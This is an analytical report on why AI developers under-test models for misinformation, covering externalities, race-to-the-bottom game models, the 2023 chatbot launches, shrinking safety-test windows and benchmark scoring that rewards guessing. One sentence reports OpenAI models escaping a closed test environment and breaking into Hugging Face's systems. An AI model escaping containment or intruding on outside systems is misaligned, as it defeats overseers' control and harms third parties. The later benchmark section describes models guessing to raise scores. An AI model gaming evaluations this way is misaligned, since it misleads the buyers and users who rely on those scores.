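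If a model can be downloaded, its developer can publish a corrected version, but someone using the original for a misinformation campaign has no reason to install the new one. That person may also be able to remove the model's refusals, so testing what the model can do without safeguards matters more than testing what it refuses. The developer has to run these tests before release if it wants to act on the results.

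Some open-weight models may not be dangerous enough to need long testing. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the relevant harm is what a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. They found that most past studies of misuse hadn't measured this clearly. If a propagandist could write equally good posts with last year's model, H may be small.

### Whether reputation makes up the difference

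One objection to the externality argument is that false output embarrasses the developer and drives away customers or investors. In the worked example, this would raise s. A bad enough scandal could make the developer's loss equal to most of the total harm, or even greater than it.

A developer is held responsible for false output only if someone notices it and connects it to the developer. That often doesn't happen with influence operations, since readers rarely know which model wrote a post. Even recorded incidents may draw little response. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed a database of 962 AI incidents, of which only 48, or 5%, had a tag showing a response from the developer, the organisation using the system or anyone else. The database relies on media reports, so it probably misses some responses.

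Criticism had a quick effect on Meta's Galactica, a set of language models for scientific work. Meta put a demo online in mid-November 2022. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) describes its output as plausible nonsense. Meta took the demo down after three days.

False output may not have been the only reason Meta withdrew Galactica. In a statement reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team thanked people for their feedback but didn't explain the decision. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* attributes the withdrawal to experts who found bias and false information. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) mentions either hallucination or disappointing performance as the reason.

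The withdrawal was also incomplete. The team still offered the models to researchers, and Snoswell and Burgess reported that anyone could still use the code. Meta removed only the demo, which was attracting ridicule and presumably earned little or no money. Embarrassment can therefore end a demo, but it's less clear that it would make a company withdraw a profitable product.

An error by Google's chatbot Bard seems to have brought a much larger penalty. In February 2023, Google advertised the new chatbot with an answer claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken them in 2004. RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value in a day. If the error caused even 1% of that loss, it cost shareholders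 $1 billion, about 700 times the highest estimate given earlier for the cost of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

But investors had other reasons to sell. Microsoft had shown a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT functions the day before, and Google's event was underwhelming. A news report collected in the AI Incident Database notes that Alphabet's shares slid during the event and suggests that investors had hoped for more. Investors who sold because of the error might have wanted Google to test more, but those who sold because Google was behind Microsoft probably wanted it to launch faster.

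Microsoft's demo contained errors too. *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Bing gave the clothing company Gap's adjusted operating margin as 5.9% when it was 3.9%. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, drew attention to the errors the following week. Google's mistake came out before its event started, so how the two companies were treated depended partly on how soon somebody checked.

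The best evidence that reputation affects decisions before release comes from Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy. After the Bard episode, he said that Google had hesitated to announce a competitor to ChatGPT because of the risk of such mistakes. Google employees, however, complained that the company had then rushed the announcement to get ahead of Microsoft. Concern for its reputation may have delayed Bard without leading anyone to check the advertisement.

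Researchers can estimate the usual penalty better by studying many incidents. An event study compares a company's share price around an event with the price expected from the rest of the market's movements. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, did this for 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. This is roughly the order one would expect if investors care mainly about lost customers, because customers can often see a wrong answer themselves.

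Song and colleagues also found that large companies' share prices fell less than those of small ones. Concern for reputation may therefore put less pressure on the companies whose models reach the most people.

Some of the other financial evidence is weaker than it looks. According to *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), AI incidents at US financial companies led to an average short-term loss of 21% relative to the market. The study covered only five companies, so one large loss could account for most of that average. For example, four losses of 5% and one of 85% would also average 21%.

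*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examined whether investors react to AI risks before anything goes wrong. It compared companies with high and low ratings on environmental, social and governance issues. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the low-rated companies did about four percentage points worse, a difference linked mainly to how companies handled privacy and data security. The study, which excluded technology companies, suggests that investors can punish careless use of AI, but not that they punish developers for misinformation.

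In other industries, the largest penalties have often followed deaths or action by regulators, and a false answer from a chatbot rarely leads to anything comparable. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Boeing's 737, which made up 48% of combined deliveries of the 737 and Airbus's competing A320 family in 2018. After the 737 MAX crashes, that share fell to 9% in 2020, and it had recovered only to 31% by 2024. Regulators had grounded the 737 MAX, so damage to Boeing's reputation doesn't explain the whole fall.

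A scandal can also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. After Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, other German carmakers lost an estimated 23.5% of their annual US sales, even after counting customers who switched to them from Volkswagen. If one developer's false output makes people distrust all chatbots, it also harms competitors' reputations, and that harm is also an externality.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a harder case for the objection because its problems have continued for years. AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024) describes a letter in which five US states urged Musk to fix the chatbot. Novak's *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (2026) recounts that Grok has since produced racist conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler".

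It is unclear whether any of this lost xAI any customers or contracts. Novak obtained complaints about Grok sent to the US Federal Trade Commission. One person mentioned a "mass cancellation" while describing a refund from a bank, but that isn't a reliable measure of lost sales. Another complained that Grok was too restricted. The US government was still backing the company in June 2026, when the Justice Department argued in a court filing, quoted by Karl Bode on the website Techdirt, that shutting off power to xAI's data centre would threaten work that supports military operations.

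Weak safeguards may even attract customers. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including SpaceX, which now owns the business behind Grok. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to bring a lagging product to tens of millions of new users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The companies' AI business says it acted promptly to tighten protections. The lawsuits concern sexualised images, but the same incentive could apply to misinformation, because a campaigner who wants three hundred fake posts will prefer a chatbot that agrees to write them.

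## How competition shortens testing

A developer with no competitors may still test too little, because other people bear much of the harm from misinformation. Competitors make each week of testing more expensive, since customers can sign up with whoever launches first. In the worked example above, a developer that bears 20% of the harm tests for 1.4 weeks when each week of delay costs it $5 million. If a competitor is about to launch and the cost rises to $10 million a week, the developer doesn't test at all.

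When every company reacts this way, they can end up in a race to the bottom, each lowering its standards to keep up with the others until all are worse off. Each developer might prefer that everyone tests, yet none will test alone. Because the race hurts developers as well as the public, they have a reason to want a rule that binds them all, whereas a developer may be content with an externality, which harms only the public.

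Such a rule would remove only the pressure to release before competitors. If every developer in the example agreed not to rush, the weekly cost of delay would fall back to $5 million and each would test for 1.4 weeks. The best testing period for everyone, assuming that delay costs the public nothing, would still be 4.6 weeks.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies have similar models, and each can test for a month or rush to launch. The numbers below are profits in arbitrary units.

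| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to test a model for misinformation or rush its release, and score the outcomes so that higher numbers are better. If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 2, although both would have got 3 by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

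Rushing is worth exactly 1 more than testing whatever the other company does, so a penalty of more than 1 for rushing makes testing the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, a company that rushes gets 2.5 if the other tests and 0.5 if the other rushes, while a company that tests gets 3 or 1. A reward of 1.5 for testing works equally well, because a company that tests then gets 4.5 or 2.5, while one that rushes gets 4 or 2.

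If a penalty for rushing works, no company rushes or pays it, whereas a reward for testing goes to both companies every time. But the penalty has to be larger if some companies get away with rushing, and it must exceed 2 if regulators catch only half of those that rush. A reward requires someone to verify the testing, since otherwise a company could rush, say that it had tested, and collect the money.

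The table doesn't include the voters near Mill Road. Two companies that spend the month fixing errors that annoy their customers get 3 each, even if neither checks whether its model will write false notices about polling stations.

Companies also launch new models every few months, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose both test until one of them rushes, after which both rush forever. The company that rushes first gains 1 now and loses 1 at every later launch. Testing is the better choice if each launch matters at least half as much to the company as the one before. This arrangement works only if each company can tell how long the other tested, and a company can easily exaggerate how long it tested.

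### What the race models add

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, examined what would make developers cooperate in games like this one. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They identified five conditions that help:

- Each company trusts the others to cooperate.
- Companies gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
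- A company that takes advantage of the others doesn't gain much.
- Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

Trusting B to test can change A's choice only if the advantage of rushing is small enough. In the table above, if A thinks that B will test with probability p, A expects 1 + 2p from testing and 2 + 2p from rushing, so rushing is better even if A is certain that B will test. Now suppose that A would get only 2.5 instead of 4 from rushing alone, perhaps because few customers switch chatbots over a month's head start. A then expects 2 + 0.5p from rushing, and testing is better if p is above two-thirds.

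A company can try to earn trust by giving something up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied such costly signals. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude chatbot until another company had released a similar product.

Askell and colleagues also considered why drug companies, which gain a lot from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They acknowledge that being first may not be worth much in AI, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If so, developers have less reason to rush.

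*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

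If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s in equilibrium, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that value is more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

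Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas when μ = 1, meaning the weakest possible team could catch up with the strongest by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
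|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build AI, disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when teams mind losing more, and, to the researchers' surprise, when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, which measures how much teams mind losing. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead takes only a tenth of the possible precautions. Language-model developers publish test scores at launch, so they have a fair idea of who is ahead, although they know less about one another's unreleased models.

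The percentages are of little use for understanding language models, because the race model has one race with one winner, whereas developers release products repeatedly. A disaster in the race model also leaves the winner with nothing, but a developer doesn't lose everything when its language model writes false notices about polling stations. A developer that loses less from harm has even less reason to be careful than the teams in the race model. The more useful finding is that close competition reduces safety even when a failure would ruin the company responsible.

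In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Careful developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Careless ones pay nothing and move faster, but they may lose everything in a disaster. The results depend on how likely a disaster is. The table covers the case where careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and the prize for finishing first is very large.

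| Chance that a careless developer loses everything | Best for developers as a group | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

The 33% comes from comparing a group of careless developers with a group of careful ones. The careless group is 1.5 times as fast but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance of disaster, so it does worse once 1.5 × (1 − p) falls below 1. The second limit is much higher because a careless developer that faces a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half.

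Only the middle row describes a race to the bottom. Han and colleagues found that in that case, penalties that slow careless developers usually work better than rewards that speed up careful ones. But strong penalties can also suppress fast development when the risk is low and moving fast is the better choice, a drawback rewards don't have. They therefore suggest rewards when the size of the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

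That advice needs adjusting for misinformation, because Han and colleagues judge what is best for the group by what developers earn. A developer loses almost nothing from false notices about Mill Road, so in this model the notices would count as low risk and carelessness would be the better choice. The warning about excessive penalties applies only if the harm to voters is also small.

Han and colleagues also tested a strategy in which a developer starts out careful and then copies its competitor's last move. This didn't help, although the threat of retaliation can support cooperation when companies launch repeatedly. In their model, a single large prize ends the race, so there may be no later round in which to retaliate. Developers therefore have some reason to cooperate if they expect many more launches, but very little if they think the next model will decide who dominates the industry.

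### The chatbot launches of 2023

Google had been cautious about chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to the *New York Times*. A Google spokesman says in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* that a research prototype is still far from something the public can safely rely on every day.

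After ChatGPT's success, Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022. The next month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described pressure to move faster at Google and Meta, based on interviews with six of their current and former employees. Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of possible harms. One of the six said Meta employees were sharing memos urging quicker approval of AI products.

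Two longer investigations followed in April. The *New York Times* based its report on 15 current and former employees and on internal documents from Google and Microsoft. The full text is in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Bloomberg based its report on 18 current and former Google workers and on internal documents. It appears in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The two groups may overlap, so the total may be fewer than 33 people.

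Google had asked its employees to try Bard before the public launch. One called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In a February message that nearly 7,000 people viewed, an employee asked the company not to launch Bard. In March two reviewers recommended blocking the release because they thought Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements, but Google opened it to some users on March 21.

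Two people told the *New York Times* that Jen Gennai, who led the reviewers' group, removed that recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether Google should launch an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders decided on a limited launch with more safeguards and disclaimers.

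About ten months before Google launched Bard, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023. OpenAI, which supplied the technology, had also warned Microsoft about the dangers of rushing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Slashdot's *Microsoft Launched Bing Chatbot Despite OpenAI Warning It Wasn't Ready*.

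In an email from March, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run and that weeks can make the difference. He wrote this after Bing's chatbot had launched, so the email is evidence of the mood at Microsoft but not of why the company launched when it did. Natasha Crampton, who led responsible AI at Microsoft, said that six years of work on ethics had let the company move quickly and thoughtfully, and that Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results.

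The internal documents make these reports stronger than interviews alone would. Still, employees who talk to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues, and Bloomberg also found people at Google who thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors. The evidence that competition made the difference is also fairly good, because Google held Meena back for safety reasons and then released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT. ChatGPT may also have influenced Google by showing that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes. According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's leaders thought people might forgive the shortcomings of a product called an "experiment".

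These accounts mostly describe what companies did with test results. Google's staff tested Bard and found that it stated falsehoods, but the company released it anyway. Another month of testing might have found more errors without changing that decision.

### Testing time since GPT-4

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it was worried that a race between AI developers could lower safety standards. The *GPT-4 System Card* gives this risk as one reason the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before launch. OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect the risk. They predicted that less publicity would reduce it, as would waiting another six months, which OpenAI did not do.

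The forecasts are an unusual case of a developer studying its own effect on competitors, though OpenAI called the method experimental and didn't publish how large an effect the forecasters expected. They also show why acting alone is difficult, since OpenAI would have borne all the disadvantages of waiting, while much of the benefit would have come from other companies working more slowly and carefully.

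In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes them as OpenAI staff or outside testers. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but expected less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. They also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version of a model than the one it released.

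Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites one person who said that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, so a week of similar testing would have missed them. It also cites a 2024 report in which a source said that OpenAI had sent out invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team ran the tests.

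Still, "six months to days" probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI's six months for GPT-4 included research and revisions as well as testing, and testers saw several versions of the model in that time. The few days for o3 seem to be the time people had for particular evaluations. A fair comparison would count the hours testers spent on each model.

In Axios' July 2026 article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios doesn't name these testers or say how many there are. It does name Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, and Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, but they mainly discuss other problems. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage limit, so they can't run large experiments even in the days they get. Good tests have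 also become more expensive. Canal said that one cybersecurity test would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

OpenAI's own system card for GPT-6 Astra is the best support for these anonymous accounts. It records that Apollo Research had three days with the model and that the AI Security Institute had not finished its work. Some outside testers of a leading model therefore had only days, although this doesn't show how long they would have had a few years earlier.

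OpenAI disputes that shorter tests are worse. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said in 2025 that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He credited automation for this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI increasingly updates models without fully retraining them, so some earlier test results may still apply.

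Automation is a reasonable defence of shorter testing when the tests use a fixed set of questions. An automated grader can check thousands of answers for factual errors overnight, so a team that once needed a month to do this by hand loses nothing by finishing sooner. Automation is less helpful for finding problems that nobody thought to look for, such as those that reportedly took two months to find in GPT-4.

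Shorter testing also doesn't show that competition was the cause. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* mentions competition from Google, Meta and xAI, and TechBriefly adds the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but automation and smaller updates would shorten testing even without competitors. Chan's explanation for the short testing periods and limited access is that developers let outsiders in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Better evidence would come from comparing similar models from the same company, some launched just before a competitor's release and others when no competing release was near. If the company tested the first group for less time, competition would be the likely cause.

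These reports are mainly about dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. For misinformation, a few days is enough to run accuracy tests and election prompts, but not a human study, and perhaps not a test of influence operations. A developer in a hurry can therefore still publish accuracy scores while skipping the tests that measure deception and persuasion.

### Why OpenAI slowed Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI, a leading developer, did the opposite of what the two-company game predicts. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model. OpenAI planned to test Astra further before any release and to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*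 (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

On August 18 OpenAI paused some of its model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites early evidence about its model Astra and a July incident in which other OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the critical threshold. It released Astra two days later and restricted access to the strongest hacking tools, as described in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

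OpenAI did this without waiting for its closest competitor. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that, a few days before the August 18 announcement, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI had good reason to worry about falling behind.

One explanation is that rushing had become riskier. The July incident was a scandal for OpenAI itself. Sam Altman said it had forced the company to pause training, and another break-in after launch would have been worse. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Consequences like these work like the penalty in the two-company game. If they are serious enough, a company tests even when its competitor doesn't.

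OpenAI may also have risked less by waiting than it seems. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI therefore had less reason to fear that its main competitor would release a similar model to everyone in the meantime.

The delay was also fairly short. Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement, though outsiders can't tell how far behind schedule that was because OpenAI hadn't published a launch date. Apollo still got only three days with the model. The episode shows that a developer can slow down despite competition, at least for a few weeks and over a danger that had just embarrassed it. Freedman expected the length and thoroughness of such efforts to depend partly on market pressure.

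### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they asked the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped with the wording and that pacing was in everyone's interest.

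One would expect this from people who think they are in a race to the bottom. A company in the two-company game won't test alone, but it would welcome a penalty that applied to both, because its profit would rise from 2 to 3. Before the letter, the main evidence that developers thought they were in such a race came from anonymous employees and theoretical models.

A company gives up much less by signing a petition than by delaying a product, and it can support a future agreement while still rushing its own releases. A slowdown could also help the companies that are already ahead by giving newer competitors less chance to catch up. OpenAI's pause was better evidence of its intentions because the company risked losing business.

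An agreement would also need a way to punish companies that break it. Askell and colleagues compared self-regulation in two other industries. Experts generally consider the US nuclear industry's inspection body more successful than the chemical industry's safety programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear body and can impose sanctions. The AI petitioners want an international system, which would be harder to enforce. American developers and officials fear that Chinese companies would catch up if the United States alone slowed down.

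Even a successful agreement might do little about misinformation. The petition is about how fast AI becomes more powerful, and several signatories worried about AI that improves itself faster than people can control. Developers could agree to train powerful models more slowly and still spend none of the extra time on election tests.

### Delays over misinformation

No leading developer appears to have announced a delay over misinformation in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI slowed Astra and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, both because of hacking. In September 2026 OpenAI held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This was a judgement about safety, but there is no sign that false claims were the problem. The clearest case of a delay over machine-written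 deception is still GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI had no chatbot business to lose.

Developers may have delayed models over misinformation without announcing it. A company that finds too many factual errors can retrain the model for another two weeks without outsiders knowing. Such delays are more likely for errors that customers notice, such as a wrong tax deadline, because fixing them makes the product better. They are less likely for disinformation, especially at OpenAI. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the company stopped assessing its models for persuasion and manipulation before release.

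Developers can justify delaying a release more easily over hacking than over misinformation. A tester can show that a model broke into a particular system, and the owner of that system will complain. Testers would find it much harder to show how many voters a model's false notices would keep at home, and those voters may never learn that a chatbot wrote the notices. Astra's hacking results also crossed a threshold that required OpenAI to act, and the company's framework has no such threshold for misinformation.

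## Why buyers and rankings often fail to reward accuracy

If a company's own rules don't require it to delay a model that makes false claims, customers might still give it a reason to by paying more for accurate models. To do this, they need to know which models are accurate. Most customers can't check many answers themselves, and the rankings they might use instead have mostly rewarded models for guessing.

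### Hidden quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the second-hand car market to explain what happens when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are "lemons" worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $7,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they keep them, and only lemons are left for sale. Once buyers realize this, the price falls to $4,000. Buyers would pay $9,000 for a car they knew was good, but sellers can't prove that a car is good.

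Something similar can happen with chatbots. Suppose customers would pay an extra $5 a month for a carefully tested chatbot, and the testing costs $2 a month per customer. If customers could tell which developers were careful, a careful developer would earn an extra $3 a month from each customer. If they couldn't, and believed that half of all developers were careful, they would pay an extra $2.50 for any chatbot. A careless developer would keep all of that, while a careful one would keep 50 cents after paying for testing. Each developer would therefore earn more by being careless, and once they all were, customers would stop paying extra.

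The comparison with used cars is too pessimistic in two respects. A developer can spread the cost of testing over millions of customers. Those customers also use the chatbot every day and can cancel, while a car buyer discovers a fault after the seller has gone. But a used car's owner usually knows whether it is a lemon, whereas a developer that skips testing may not know how often its model is wrong, so it couldn't tell customers even if it wanted to.

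Users notice a falsehood when something later reveals it. A programmer finds out within seconds that code doesn't run, but a student may never find out that a plausible date for a minor battle was invented. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes errors harder to spot. Users can judge speed, tone and friendliness in every answer but accuracy in only a few, so competition for users pushes developers towards the qualities users can easily judge.

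### How scoring rewards guessing

A buyer who can't check a model's answers can look up its score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of scoring benchmarks encourages models to make things up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues start with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so that birthday has to be in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to make up at least 20% of birthdays before post-training. Hallucination is still avoidable, because a model can answer "I don't know". Post-training could teach it to do so, but most benchmarks give that answer no credit.

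A typical benchmark awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering never lowers the expected score, however small p is. A model that guesses at every birthday will be right about once in 365 times, which is enough to beat an otherwise identical model that abstains.

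Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" still scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is more than 0 only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model's answer about the baker's tax deadline has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 for "I don't know".

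| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table apply different penalties to the published percentages.

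| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

A buyer who saw only the share of right answers would choose o4-mini, even though it was wrong nearly three times as often as the newer model. With either penalty for wrong answers, the newer model scores clearly better, though a model that never answered would score higher than both.

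In April 2026 Kalai and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which checks this comparison. They ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on the same questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with a statement that wrong answers would not be penalized. GPT-5-mini's share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first because it declined to answer many questions, and it would have done better on an ordinary leaderboard if OpenAI had trained it to guess.

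They also tested whether scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models tested, but it also reduced right answers. Grok 4's share of right answers fell from 49% to 36%, which would drop it several places on a leaderboard. With a one-point penalty for each error, the safeguard raised its score from 2 to 21 points per 100 questions. The researchers also tried stating the scoring rule in the question and, when there was no penalty, having the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining. With these changes, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

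Kalai and colleagues therefore want existing benchmarks to state a penalty in the question, instead of leaving the problem to separate hallucination tests that buyers may ignore. This wouldn't fully match ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how much a mistake would matter. It also depends on the model estimating reasonably well when its answers might be wrong. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by never answering. Nor does a penalty prevent falsehoods that a model gives high confidence, such as a claim that vaccines cause autism learned from thousands of web pages.

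### Whether benchmarks have changed

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, grades conversations from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

Some prominent rankings have since begun to penalise errors. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers subjects such as business, health and law. A model gains points for right answers, loses points for wrong ones and loses nothing for declining to answer. Anthropic used a similar net score, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. This rule rewards guessing only when a model is more than 50% confident, a threshold that might be too low for questions about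 medication.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, so it must get about 12% of questions wrong and decline about 9%. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. Two versions of Gemini 4 do so only 4% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, has the next lowest rate, 8%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still get a low rate by declining most of them, so a buyer needs to see accuracy as well.

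Separate hallucination scores have a limited effect if everyone looks at the main ranking, but AA-Omniscience also counts towards Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index. According to a breakdown by Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on the benchmark makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index, and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%. Even these small weights are enough to discourage wild guesses. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and declines the rest. If the index adds the two parts, the model gets 6 points for accuracy and all 5 for avoiding hallucinations. If it instead guesses at the remaining 40% and gets a quarter of them right, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it answers the other 30% wrongly instead of declining them. It then gets 7 points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucinations, so its total falls from 11 to 7.

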